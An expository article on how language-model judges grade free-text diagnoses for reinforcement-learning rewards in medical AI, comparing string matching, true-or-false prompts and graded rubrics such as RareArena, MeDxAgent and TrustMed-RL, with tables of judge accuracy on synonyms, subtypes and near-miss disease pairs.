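# Language models as judges of diagnostic equivalence in reinforcement-learning rewards

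## How a free-text diagnosis becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an answer, a procedure gives it a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In arithmetic, a few lines of code can score an answer by checking whether two numbers are equal. Diagnoses are harder to check this way because they are written in ordinary words and most diseases have several names. Since late 2024, developers of medical models have therefore often used a second language model to compare the model's diagnosis with the correct one.

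The *policy* is the model in training, which reads a case and produces a diagnosis. The *reference label* is the diagnosis on record for that case, which training treats as correct. The *judge*, which some papers call a verifier, is the language model that decides whether the policy's diagnosis and the reference label name the same disease, and returns a grade. The *reward* is the number that training computes from that grade, so what the policy learns about being right depends on the judge's decision.

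### One case through the loop

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs*, describe a 51-year-old man who has become steadily more tired and breathless over two months. He has crackles at the base of both lungs and no heart murmur. His electrocardiogram shows an irregularly irregular rhythm without P waves, the small deflections that normally precede each heartbeat. A chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart, and an ultrasound shows a dilated left ventricle that pumps weakly. The task is to name the most likely cause of his heart condition, and the reference label is "chronic supraventricular tachycardia", a long-lasting fast rhythm that starts above the ventricles.

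The policy receives the case but not the label. It picks its words partly at random, so it can give different diagnoses when it answers the same case several times. Suppose it writes the four diagnoses in the table below, which are made up for illustration. The judge compares each one with the label and returns true or false, which the training program converts to 1 or 0.

| Policy's answer | Judge's grade | Reward | Advantage |
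| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronic supraventricular tachycardia | True | 1 | +1 |
| Long-standing SVT | True | 1 | +1 |
| Atrial fibrillation | False | 0 | −1 |
| Viral myocarditis | False | 0 | −1 |

The last column comes from group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a training method that scores each answer against the other answers to the same case. It computes an *advantage* for every answer:

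advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives +1 for the first two answers and −1 for the other two. The sign and size of each value determine the direction and strength of the update. GRPO changes the policy's weights so that, after a case like this one, the words of the first two answers become slightly more probable and the words of the other two slightly less.

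Either grade would be defensible in the third row. An irregularly irregular rhythm without P waves is the textbook sign of atrial fibrillation, which cardiologists sometimes count among the supraventricular tachycardias, though they sometimes reserve that name for other fast rhythms. If the judge had returned true, the advantage of "atrial fibrillation" would have been +0.58 instead of −1, and training would have made the policy more likely to give that answer instead of less likely.

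Only differences between rewards within the group affect the update. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged. If every answer earns the same grade, the advantages are zero and the case contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) applies this scheme to whole consultations. Its policy is an 8-billion-parameter model that reads text and images. The model questions a simulated patient, orders tests and then commits to a diagnosis, typically after 20 to 30 decisions. The cases come from published reports of rare diseases. Training consists of 256 updates, each with 16 cases and nine consultations per case. The total is nearly 37,000 consultations, which would be impractical for physicians to grade.

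The algorithm Zhan and colleagues prefer adds a second advantage, which compares single steps taken at similar stages of different consultations. Leaving it out gives the GRPO version. Accuracy on 2,500 test cases rose from 24.7 to 34.5 percent with GRPO, and to 37.1 percent with the step-level term. The same scoring procedure produced these figures and the training rewards. They also tested whether dividing by the standard deviation improves accuracy. Without the division, accuracy fell from 41.7 to 39.8 percent on the test cases that models had solved in earlier probing. They keep the divisor from dropping below 0.125 because very small reward differences within a group would otherwise produce very large advantages.

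### False positives and false negatives

A judge can accept a wrong diagnosis, which is a false positive, or reject a correct one, which is a false negative. The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong diagnoses that the judge accepts, and the *false negative rate* is the share of correct diagnoses that it rejects.

The false-accept rate is a share of the wrong answers, while the false-reject rate is a share of the correct ones. This difference matters a good deal when the policy is usually wrong. If both rates are 5 percent and the policy gets a quarter of its cases right, then out of 100 answers the judge accepts about 24 of the 25 correct ones and about 4 of the 75 wrong ones. Roughly one in seven rewarded answers is then wrong, although the judge is right 95 percent of the time.

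### Comparing strings, and avoiding the comparison

The method that takes the least compute uses a simple program instead of a language model as the judge. The program checks whether the policy's text matches the reference label character by character, or whether the label appears anywhere in the answer. This works fairly well in mathematics. *Baichuan-M1* (Baichuan Inc., 2025) includes diagnoses from textbooks and case histories among the answers that a rule-based reward can cover, and names high reliability as the main advantage of such rewards.

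String matching is reliable only when both texts use the same name for the disease. "Long-standing SVT" shares no words with "chronic supraventricular tachycardia". Berger's disease is another name for IgA nephropathy, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis may appear as ALS or Lou Gehrig's disease. Allowing small differences in spelling does not solve this, because similarly spelled names can refer to very different conditions. Hyperkalemia and hypokalemia differ by two letters but are opposite disorders of blood potassium. Searching for the label inside the answer can also be too lenient, because an answer that mentions chronic supraventricular tachycardia only to rule it out still contains the label.

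Chen and colleagues measured how often string matching misgrades answers. They hand-checked gradings from two stages of their training and compared them with a regular expression that searches the response for the correct answer. The regular expression was right in 70.5 percent of gradings from the first stage and 74.5 percent from the second. The sample was apparently 200 gradings per stage, judging by these percentages. The answers came from medical exam questions, which cover more than diagnosis, so the method's accuracy on disease names alone could be higher or lower.

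In a related task, a grading program was too strict far more often than too lenient. In *ClinicalBench*, Stinard (2026) asked several language models 400 questions about hospital records, such as whether a patient still has a given condition. The program graded the answers by looking for keywords as whole words. Stinard, an emergency physician, then rated 240 of the answers without knowing which version of the system had produced them. The program agreed with Stinard on 54.2 percent of the items. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.18, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The program was too strict on 97 items (40.4 percent) and too lenient on 13 (5.4 percent). These percentages are shares of all 240 items, not the false negative and false positive rates defined above.

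Stinard traced 63 percent of the 97 too-strict errors to the reference answers, which leaves about 36 for the keyword matching itself. Software had drafted the references, and it treated "history of" heart failure as a resolved condition, whereas clinicians mean that it is chronic. Over half of the reference answers were defective. The only reviewer had also designed the benchmark and the system under test, which is a real weakness, but two outside physicians who examined a set of 100 items found even more defects than he did.

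The lenient errors occurred because, for some categories of question, the program only checked for a word such as "current". It therefore counted "not found in current records" as correct when the reference called the condition currently active. When Stinard had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, grade the answers instead, it agreed with the physician on 17 of 30 pilot items, compared with 14 for the program. The sample is small, but a gain of this size is about what one would expect if the references were the larger problem. Even a judge that compares texts perfectly will reject a correct diagnosis when the reference is wrong.

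Multiple-choice questions avoid the matching problem because a program only has to compare the letter the policy picks with the letter in the answer key. Onyame, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) first drafted the questions for *CURE-MED*, a project on medical reasoning in 13 languages, as multiple choice because discrete answers are easy to check at scale and the options clarify what the question means. But the format is less realistic, since patients do not arrive with a list of four possible diagnoses, and a list that contains the right disease makes the diagnosis easier. It also rewards guessing, because with four options a policy that knows nothing earns the reward a quarter of the time. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for dropping the options.

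Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on the original multiple-choice items barely helped. Scores rose on two of five medical benchmarks and fell on the other three. But that experiment trained the model to reproduce the correct option without reasoning first, so it is weak evidence of how well multiple choice would work as a source of rewards.

Both groups compromised by rewriting multiple-choice items as open questions. Chen and colleagues began with 192,000 exam questions. They removed short questions and those that three small models all answered correctly, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o remove any whose answer might be ambiguous or not unique. GPT-4o rewrote the rest as open questions, each with a concise standard answer, which left about 40,000. The filtering makes grading easier because a single, clear answer leaves less room for dispute. A diagnosis from a published case report has not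 been filtered this way and may include a subtype, a cause and a second disease in the same line.

### The true-or-false prompt

Chen and colleagues considered exact matching impractical because medical terms have so many aliases. Their *HuatuoGPT-o1* of December 2024 instead used GPT-4o as the judge. They describe it as the first work to build medical reasoning on checkable problems and a medical verifier. The three-sentence prompt gives GPT-4o the policy's response and the reference answer, with the central instruction "Compare the model response with the reference answer and determine its correctness." GPT-4o then outputs the single word True or False.

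Both stages of training used the judge's True or False verdict. In the first stage, GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning for a question and, whenever the judge returned False, tried again with a different strategy, such as backtracking or checking its own work. Chains that ended in True became examples for supervised training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, a response received a reward of 1 if the judge marked its answer correct, 0.1 if the answer was incorrect, and 0 if the response skipped the required thinking. The main runs used PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO. PPO trains a separate model to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average.

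On the same hand-checked gradings where string matching was right 70.5 and 74.5 percent of the time, GPT-4o was right 96.5 percent of the time in the first stage and 94.5 percent in the second. An 8-billion-parameter judge that the team trained on 20,000 gradings also got above 90 percent. Both were clearly more accurate than string matching, but it is less clear how good they are in absolute terms, because the team did not separate false positives from false negatives. In a sample of 200, 94.5 percent accuracy means 11 errors. If a quarter of the answers were correct, those errors could mean a false negative rate of 22 percent with no false positives, or a false positive rate of about 7 percent with no false negatives.

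Some indirect evidence suggests that the rewards were good enough to learn from. Reinforcement learning raised the 8-billion-parameter model's average score on a set of medical benchmarks from 59.8 to 63.9. Those benchmarks have fixed answer options, so measuring the gain did not depend on the judge.

In January 2026, Onyame and colleagues used a near copy of this prompt, again with GPT-4o and a True or False output, to score their finished models on the test set. During training, which used GRPO with 16 answers per question, a different model, GPT-4.1, scored the answers with a different prompt. They describe this as a guard against bias from using one model for both jobs. Under the training prompt, GPT-4.1 gives a score between 0.0 and 1.0 for correctness and medical validity, with 1.0 for a response that is clinically sound and semantically correct even if its wording differs from the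 reference. The prompt does not describe what would earn 0.5. The score makes up 65 percent of the reward, and the rest is for answering in the language of the question and following the required format.

The true-or-false prompt gives no rule for the cases where a physician would hesitate. The breathless man's label shows several of them:

- "Atrial fibrillation" may be a subtype of the label, or a different disease, depending on whose definition the judge follows.
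- "Supraventricular tachycardia" drops the word "chronic", which is the part that explains why the heart muscle has failed.
- "Chronic supraventricular tachycardia and alcoholic cardiomyopathy" contains the label and adds a condition that nothing in the case supports.
- "Tachycardia-induced cardiomyopathy" names the damage to the heart and only implies the rhythm that caused it.

The judge has to return True or False for each of these, and where it draws the line depends on its training, so two models may draw it in different places. The prompt of Chen and colleagues also omits the question, so their judge isn't told whether the question was about the cause of the heart condition or the condition itself. Later projects specified more of these boundaries. The judge of Zhan and colleagues, for example, chooses among four grades, from a full match to no match.

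## When two disease names count as the same diagnosis

Suppose the reference label is "type 1 diabetes" and the policy answers "diabetes". Type 1 is one kind of diabetes, but medical knowledge alone does not settle whether an answer that leaves out the type should count as correct. Somebody has to choose a convention before a judge can be right or wrong about the pair. Developers write that convention into a *rubric*, the rules the judge uses to grade answers, and published rubrics differ a good deal.

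### Seven relations between a prediction and a label

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells in the pancreas that make insulin. A prediction can relate to this label in at least seven ways:

- Synonym: "insulin-dependent diabetes mellitus" is an older name for the same disease.
- Narrower: "fulminant type 1 diabetes" is a rare form that develops within days.
- Broader: "diabetes mellitus" covers type 1, type 2 and several other kinds.
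- Sibling subtype: "type 2 diabetes" is another kind of diabetes, in which the body usually still makes insulin but responds poorly to it.
- Related but different disease: "diabetes insipidus" also causes thirst and heavy urination, but it is a disorder of water balance and does not involve blood sugar.
- Component or complication: "ketoacidosis", a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, is often the emergency that brings type 1 diabetes to light.
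- Unrelated: "migraine".

Much of the disagreement comes from predictions that are narrower or broader than the label, and there is a reasonable case for accepting either. If the label is "type 1 diabetes", the broader answer "diabetes mellitus" is true whenever the label is, but it does not distinguish type 1 from other kinds of diabetes. The narrower answer "fulminant type 1 diabetes" makes that distinction but adds a claim that may be false. The label does not record whether the patient's diabetes was fulminant, so a judge that sees only the two names cannot check.

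### Three rubrics on the same pairs

RareArena is a benchmark of rare-disease cases that covers more than 4,000 diseases and has 49,760 cases in its larger task, according to *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (2026). As Zhan and colleagues summarize its rules, the judge gives 2 points for a synonym of the correct diagnosis, 1 for a broader term that the rules credit, and 0 for anything else.

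*MeDxAgent* (Sanghvi, Akash and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of language models that questions a simulated patient and then names a disease. The judge, GPT-4o, marks a prediction correct if it exactly matches the label, is a synonym for it or names a more specific subtype. It marks more general predictions wrong.

The four grades of TrustMed-RL depend on the notion of a *qualifier*, a detail added to a disease name such as its subtype, site, cause, stage or severity:

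- FULL (1.00) means the same fully specified disease.
- CORE (0.85) means the right disease with a qualifier missing or wrong.
- PARTIAL (0.50) means that the answer misses the disease but correctly names a part of the diagnosis, such as the infecting organism or a complication.
- NULL (0) means no valid match. Belonging to the same broad family of diseases, or affecting the same organ, is not enough for a higher grade.

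Applied to the diabetes example, the written rules give these grades:

| Prediction for "type 1 diabetes" | Relation | RareArena | MeDxAgent | TrustMed-RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insulin-dependent diabetes mellitus | Synonym | 2 | True | 1.00 |
| Fulminant type 1 diabetes | Narrower | 0 | True | 0.85 |
| Diabetes mellitus | Broader | 1 | False | 0.85 |
| Type 2 diabetes | Sibling subtype | 0 | False | 0.85 or 0 |
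| Diabetes insipidus | Different disease | 0 | False | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis | Complication | 0 | False | 0.50 or 0 |
| Migraine | Unrelated | 0 | False | 0 |

The rubrics agree on how to treat synonyms, different diseases and unrelated ones, but they differ on specificity. RareArena credits an answer that is broader than the reference diagnosis and rejects a narrower one, while MeDxAgent does the reverse. TrustMed-RL accepts both but gives them slightly less credit.

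The type 2 diabetes row is the hardest to fill in. The prompt of Sanghvi and colleagues uses type 1 and type 2 diabetes as its example of distinct conditions that the judge must not match. In TrustMed-RL, a wrong subtype counts as a wrong qualifier, which suggests a grade of 0.85, but its prompt also instructs the judge to match only "the SAME disease entity". The grade therefore depends on whether the judge treats the two types as forms of one disease or as two diseases that share a name. Doctors could defend either view, because both types raise blood sugar and damage the eyes and kidneys but have different causes.

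The row for ketoacidosis has a similar gap. Zhan and colleagues define PARTIAL as naming an explicit constituent of the reference diagnosis, so "ketoacidosis" should earn 0.50 only if the label includes it. The judge's prompt leaves out this condition and requires only a "meaningful diagnostic component".

### What the CORE grade is worth

TrustMed-RL reduces its four grades to two during training. The training program converts the judge's score into credit for the diagnosis, using a cut-off of 0.85. If the label and the answer each contain one condition, CORE scores exactly 0.85 and receives a credit of 1, the same as FULL. PARTIAL scores below the cut-off and receives 0. The one exception is a credit of 0.5 when a separate check against disease databases strongly contradicts the match. In a group of answers to the same case, "diabetes mellitus" and "type 1 diabetes" would therefore receive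 equal credit, and the update would not favor the more exact answer.

The accuracy figures in the previous section also count CORE matches as correct. Zhan and colleagues report a strict accuracy too, which requires a FULL match for every condition in the label. The table gives both as percentages of the 2,500 test cases. HealthGPT-Pro-27B is an open-weight medical model about three times the size of TrustMed-RL.

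| Model | FULL or CORE | FULL only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 54.2 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4o | 37.9 | 20.8 |
| TrustMed-RL | 37.1 | 15.3 |
| HealthGPT-Pro-27B | 34.5 | 18.1 |
| TrustMed-RL before reinforcement learning | 24.7 | 9.0 |

More than half of TrustMed-RL's accuracy comes from answers with a missing or wrong qualifier. TrustMed-RL beats HealthGPT-Pro-27B under the lenient rule but loses to it under the strict one. GPT-5's lead over GPT-4o shrinks from 16 points to about one.

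The policy learned to give fuller diagnoses even though CORE and FULL earned equal credit, with strict accuracy rising from 9.0 to 15.3 percent during reinforcement learning. But the share of accepted cases that were fully specified rose only from 36 to 41 percent, compared with 55 percent for GPT-4o. It is hard to say how much of that gap comes from the reward, because GPT-4o differs from an 8-billion-parameter model in many other ways.

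### Rules that do not add up to an equivalence

*MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of medical consultations that run over several turns, uses a different standard. Its judge prompt treats "pneumonia" and "community-acquired pneumonia" as equivalent, apparently in both directions, because the core diagnosis is the same. It does the same for "stroke" and "ischemic stroke", a stroke caused by a blocked artery, as long as nothing implies a hemorrhage. The judge can apply that condition because its prompt includes the patient description. The judges of Sanghvi and colleagues and Zhan and colleagues receive only the two diagnoses, so they cannot tell whether the case already made the missing qualifier obvious.

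If a judge accepts near matches, "pneumonia" matches both "community-acquired pneumonia" and "hospital-acquired pneumonia". Those two are different diagnoses, because different bacteria tend to cause them and doctors choose different antibiotics. Equivalence in the mathematical sense is transitive, meaning that if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. A rule that ignores a qualifier when only one name includes it, but respects qualifiers when both names do, is not transitive.

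MeDxAgent's rule is instead asymmetric. "Type 1 diabetes" is a correct answer when the label is "diabetes", but not the reverse. If the label is "diabetes", a judge that follows the subtype rule would have to accept both "type 1 diabetes" and "type 2 diabetes", although at most one normally fits the patient. The rule's strictness in a given case therefore depends on how much detail the label's writer happened to include.

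Even synonyms and subtypes are easy to confuse. Sanghvi and colleagues give "malignant melanoma" as an example of a subtype of "melanoma", but doctors use both names for the same cancer. The judge prompt in *Inflated Excellence or True Performance?* (2025), a paper on diagnostic benchmarks, instead treats a broader term as a synonym. It tells the judge to decide whether a prediction is "medically equivalent" to the answer, with no rule for broader or narrower terms. Its one example of equivalent terminology is "upper respiratory tract infection = common cold". People often use these terms interchangeably, but strictly speaking, upper respiratory tract infection is a broader category that also includes sinusitis and bacterial sore throats. A judge that generalizes from this example would accept some broader terms as synonyms, and the prompt sets no limit on how broad they may be.

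Two projects can also use similar scales but count the scores differently. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026), a study of how well models gather evidence from simulated patients, uses a scale much like RareArena's, with 2 for an exact match, 1 for a broader category that contains the label, and 0 otherwise. But its success rate counts a case only if the top-ranked diagnosis scores 2, so a broader answer counts as a failure.

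### How closely a judge follows its rubric

A judge may not follow the rubric it is given. To test this, Zhan and colleagues built their own versions of the RareArena and MeDxAgent judges and ran them on 100 pairs of disease names. They took the pairs from ORDO, a curated database of rare diseases with their synonyms and parent-child relations (a *disease ontology*). ORDO records how the two names in each pair are related, so each rubric prescribes a definite grade for the pair. The researchers ran each judge three times and took its most frequent grade. The table shows how many pairs received the grade that the judge's own rubric prescribes.

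| Relation | Pairs | RareArena rules | MeDxAgent rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Prediction narrower than label | 20 | 5 | 13 |
| Prediction broader than label | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Sibling subtypes | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| Different diseases in one small group | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| Unrelated | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 79 | 88 |

Narrower predictions account for most of the misses. On the other 80 pairs, the two judges followed their rules 74 and 75 times. The RareArena judge gave credit to 15 of the 20 narrower predictions, although its rules prescribe a score of 0. This wasn't random, because the judge gave 98 of the 100 pairs the same grade in all three runs. The wording of the scale plausibly explains part of this. As Zhan and colleagues summarize it, the scale mentions synonyms and broader terms but covers narrower ones only under its catch-all score of 0. Without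 an explicit instruction, a language model may follow the ordinary view that a subtype of the right disease is a good answer.

The MeDxAgent judge rejected seven predictions that were narrower than the label and should have been accepted under its rules. Two instructions in the published prompt can conflict in such cases. The first is to accept a more specific subtype of the label, and the second, on the next line, is to be strict when "clinically distinct subtypes are involved". The judge also accepted four predictions that were broader than the label. Sanghvi and colleagues state in their paper that broader predictions are wrong, but the prompt doesn't mention them. It only instructs the judge to reject diseases that are related but not equivalent.

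These results come from rebuilt judges, and they measure how well the judges followed their rules, not whether the rules make medical sense. The mix of pairs is also artificial, since a real policy may produce narrower answers far more or less often than one time in five. Still, a judge that followed RareArena's rules perfectly would contradict MeDxAgent's rules on 40 of these 100 pairs, which are all the narrower and broader ones. That is more than the 21 and 12 pairs on which the judges broke their own rules.

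### How physicians grade

One might hope to settle the convention by asking what physicians do, but their scales vary too. Del Monte, Barolo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic efficacy of large language models in the pediatric emergency department*, compared five language models with 23 physicians on 80 cases from a children's hospital in Turin. Everyone gave a main diagnosis and two alternatives. The two main investigators graded each response against the child's final diagnosis:

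- 1 for a correct main diagnosis
- 0.75 if the correct diagnosis was among the alternatives
- 0.5 for a main diagnosis that was correct but not precise
- 0.25 if an alternative was correct but not precise
- 0 if everything was wrong

They chose this scale to avoid penalizing "incomplete or imprecise diagnoses that still demonstrated adequate clinical reasoning". It gives credit for the reasoning behind an answer, which cannot be judged from two disease names alone. They do not define "precise", so the two graders had to decide what separated a 1 from a 0.5, and discussed their disagreements until they reached consensus.

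One of the 80 cases was a child with new type 1 diabetes. A main diagnosis of "diabetes" would have earned 0.5 if the graders considered it imprecise. That is the same as in RareArena but well below the 0.85 in TrustMed-RL. It is also less than the 0.75 for ranking some other disease first and "type 1 diabetes" second. The scale gives precision more weight than rank, which is debatable in an emergency department, where a doctor who suspects any kind of diabetes will measure the child's blood sugar immediately.

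In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models for diagnoses "as specific and complete as possible", based on 47 admission notes from Chinese hospitals. They report accuracy as the share of cases a model got right, which was 64 percent for the two best models. They sort the errors by cause instead of giving partial credit for near misses.

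How they prepared the reference diagnoses is more instructive than the scale. Two physicians from the relevant specialty checked every admission diagnosis, and a senior colleague settled disagreements. The physicians did not see later records, so that hindsight would not influence them. The reference therefore contains only what a specialist could conclude from the notes the model was given.

RareArena's labels can be more specific than the case text supports. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* describes a screening task in which the text stops before any diagnostic tests, such as genome sequencing for genetic diseases. If the label names a genetic subtype, it may be impossible to identify without the missing test. A strict rubric would then reward lucky guesses, so partial credit for the broader name seems fairer. The argument for partial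 credit is weaker for RareArena's confirmation task, where the text runs up to the final diagnosis, and for TrustMed-RL, whose policy can order tests. In TrustMed-RL, a missing subtype may mean that the policy did not order the right test.

### When a missing qualifier changes treatment

Some qualifiers in a disease name decide the treatment, while others hardly matter. A surgeon who reads "appendicitis" instead of "acute appendicitis" will do nothing differently. But drugs that dissolve clots can limit the damage of an ischemic stroke and make a bleeding stroke much worse. Similarly, people with type 1 diabetes need insulin to survive, whereas many people with type 2 manage for years on tablets. A doctor who treats type 1 as type 2 and withholds insulin risks causing ketoacidosis, which can be fatal.

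The cause of a disease can matter just as much. Bacterial meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain, requires immediate antibiotics, while most viral cases clear up without specific treatment. TrustMed-RL's rubric lists the cause among the qualifiers. If the judge treats "bacterial" as a qualifier of meningitis, then an answer of "viral meningitis" for a patient with bacterial meningitis earns a CORE grade and counts as an accurate diagnosis. It receives 0.85, the same as an answer that omits "acute" from "acute appendicitis".

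How much detail is enough also depends on what the model is for. "Stroke" is enough for a system that decides whether to call an ambulance, but not for one that recommends clot-dissolving drugs. The same is true of Gaucher disease, a rare inherited disorder in which a fatty substance builds up in the organs. If a model is helping doctors find the cause of a child's enlarged spleen, the disease name gives them most of what they need, because they can then confirm it with an enzyme test. A model that helps plan treatment must also identify the type, because infusions of the missing enzyme work well in type 1 but do not reach the brain, which types 2 and 3 also damage.

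A rubric could account for these differences by asking whether the policy's answer would lead to the same treatment as the label. Terms in existing rubrics, such as "clinically distinct" subtypes and "clinically relevant" qualifiers, hint at this test, but the rubrics don't define what makes a difference relevant. To apply a treatment rule, the judge would need to see the case and know current practice, and the correct grade could change when a new drug appears. Two different diseases with the same treatment would also pass as equivalent unless the rubric first required the right disease. The judge could also make more mistakes, because comparing treatments is harder than deciding whether two names match.

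## Errors on synonyms, subtypes and wording

Zhan and colleagues used their four-grade rubric to count the mistakes that eight language models made when grading pairs of disease names. Each model graded the same 100 pairs from ORDO three times. The reward in TrustMed-RL also includes an ontology lookup that can raise a low grade, but the results below come from the judges alone.

### One hundred pairs of rare diseases

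The pairs fall into the same six classes as in the test of the rebuilt RareArena and MeDxAgent judges, but the target rewards come from TrustMed-RL's rubric. The target is 1.00 for the 20 synonyms. It is 0.85 for the 20 narrower predictions, the same 20 pairs with prediction and label swapped, and the 10 pairs of sibling subtypes, such as types 1 and 3 of Gaucher disease. It is 0 for the 20 unrelated pairs and the 10 pairs of sibling disorders, which are different diseases from one small ORDO group. Wilson disease and Menkes disease, which both disturb the body's handling of copper, would be such a pair.

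The table gives each judge's mean reward by class. The last column is the average distance between reward and target over all 100 pairs. Every judge gave unrelated pairs a reward of zero, so they have no column.

| Judge | Synonym (1.00) | Narrower (0.85) | Broader (0.85) | Sibling subtypes (0.85) | Sibling disorders (0) | Mean error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.978 | 0.823 | 0.772 | 0.765 | 0.135 | 0.057 |
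| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.993 | 0.830 | 0.815 | 0.645 | 0.220 | 0.067 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.993 | 0.772 | 0.772 | 0.340 | 0.085 | 0.098 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.887 | 0.762 | 0.797 | 0.370 | 0.135 | 0.118 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 0.970 | 0.722 | 0.730 | 0.255 | 0.050 | 0.123 |
| GPT-4o | 0.935 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.000 | 0.085 | 0.159 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.878 | 0.680 | 0.680 | 0.085 | 0.000 | 0.169 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.485 | 0.340 | 0.340 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.392 |

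The stronger models made few errors on synonyms. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 both averaged 0.993, which is what 19 FULL grades and one CORE would give. GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.485, so it gave a FULL grade to fewer than half of the synonyms. This may be because many rare diseases have an alternative name that few texts use, which a small model is less likely to have learned.

GPT-4.1-mini matters most here because it graded the answers during TrustMed-RL's training. It averaged 0.680 on narrower predictions and the same on broader ones, which is what 16 CORE grades and four zeros would give in each group. A CORE grade is just enough to earn credit in training, so each of those zeros would turn an accepted diagnosis into a rejected one. Four misses in 20 gives only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 6 to 44 percent.

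Swapping the prediction and the label made little difference to any judge. The largest gap between the two directions was 0.051, for Gemma. The prompt explicitly allows a specific disease to match a generic label and has no such sentence for the reverse, but the judges credited broader predictions about as often as more specific ones. The definition of CORE, which covers missing qualifiers, may explain this.

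The judges' scores differed most on sibling subtypes, from 0.000 for both GPT-4o models to 0.765 for Gemma. The low scores may not be errors, because the rubric and the prompt conflict on such pairs, for example when the answer is type 2 diabetes and the label is type 1. If the target for these ten pairs were 0, as it would be under MeDxAgent's rules, GPT-4o's mean error would fall from 0.159 to 0.074, the lowest of the eight judges, and Gemma's would rise from 0.057 to about 0.125, the second highest. The ranking of the judges therefore depends heavily on how these ten pairs should be scored, which is debatable.

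Apart from that class, the common errors were missed subtypes and parent diseases and, for the weaker models, missed synonyms. Most errors were too strict, including all of GPT-4.1-mini's. Only sibling disorders received much undeserved credit. Claude Sonnet 5 gave them the most, an average of 0.220 per pair, which is equivalent to two CORE grades and one PARTIAL in ten pairs. Claude and Gemma were the most likely to match sibling subtypes and among the most likely to match sibling disorders. The prompt may explain some of the strictness, since it ends with a warning against matching diseases that merely share anatomy, histology or imaging features.

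### Near misses

The ORDO pairs are a weak test of leniency. Only 30 of them have a target of 0, and 20 of those consist of unrelated diseases. A judge that makes no errors on those 20 could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 17 percent. A policy with some medical knowledge will also rarely give an unrelated diagnosis, such as migraine for a case of diabetes. Its wrong answers tend to resemble the right one, and judges do worse on a larger set of pairs with similar diagnoses.

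*Large Language Models as Oracles for Ontology Alignment* (Lushnei, Shumskyi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to find entries in two medical databases that stand for the same concept. A conventional matching program proposed the pairs, and a language model judged only those the program was uncertain about. The prompt gave each entry's name, synonyms and a broader category, followed by the question "Do they mean the same thing?" The table shows the error rates of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the five models in the main comparison, on two sets of disease names.

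| Databases | Equivalent pairs | Wrongly rejected | Different pairs | Wrongly accepted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OMIM (genetic disorders) and ORDO | 172 | 5.8% | 227 | 12.4% |
| NCI Thesaurus (cancer research terms) and Disease Ontology | 364 | 15.1% | 492 | 30.3% |

Here the false positive rate is about twice the false negative rate, whereas in the ORDO test the false negative rate was higher. The selection of hard pairs probably explains much of the difference, and the lack of a warning against near matches in the prompt may explain some. The prompt also helped the model by listing each term's synonyms, which a reward judge normally lacks. However, the reference matches come from public resources such as MONDO and may contain mistakes, so some of the apparent false positives could be correct.

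A model that is strict in one setting can be lenient in another. GPT-4o-mini was by far the strictest judge in the ORDO test, but when Lushnei and colleagues asked it about hard pairs of anatomical terms, it accepted 49 percent of the different pairs as well as 91 percent of the equivalent ones. Anatomical terms are more familiar than the names of rare diseases, and the question was looser than in the ORDO test.

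The wording and layout of a prompt can affect a judge's answers even more than its content. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, recognized 76 percent of the equivalent anatomical terms when the prompt used ordinary sentences and listed synonyms. It recognized 8 percent when the prompt listed the terms and their parent categories in structured fields. Larger models varied less, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash also did best with ordinary sentences and synonyms. It would therefore be wise to repeat any earlier accuracy test after changing the layout of a judge's prompt.

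### Abbreviations, eponyms and translated names

Judges must handle varied wording, because models rarely phrase a diagnosis the same way twice. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) examines whether models change their diagnosis to agree with a patient's belief, which requires deciding when two names mean the same disease. The method first looks up both names in UMLS, a US database that combines many medical vocabularies. For names that UMLS lacks, it uses a model that measures similarity of meaning. On DiagnosisArena, a set of cases with long and specific diagnoses, the UMLS lookup resolved only 31 to 80 percent of the names, depending on the model that wrote them. Comparing the rest as plain text would have added 22.2 percentage points to the rate at which GPT-5.6 Luna appeared to change its diagnosis.

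Developers usually handle this variation with an instruction in the judge prompt. Sanghvi and colleagues tell the judge to treat abbreviations and common-name variants as equivalent. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) adds examples, such as "MI", "myocardial infarction" and "heart attack", or "HCM" and "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy". These examples cover names that any current model can match, but they help less with ambiguous abbreviations such as "MS", which can stand for multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve). If the label is "mitral stenosis" and the policy answers "MS", a judge that sees only the two names will probably accept the match, even if the policy used "MS" for multiple sclerosis.

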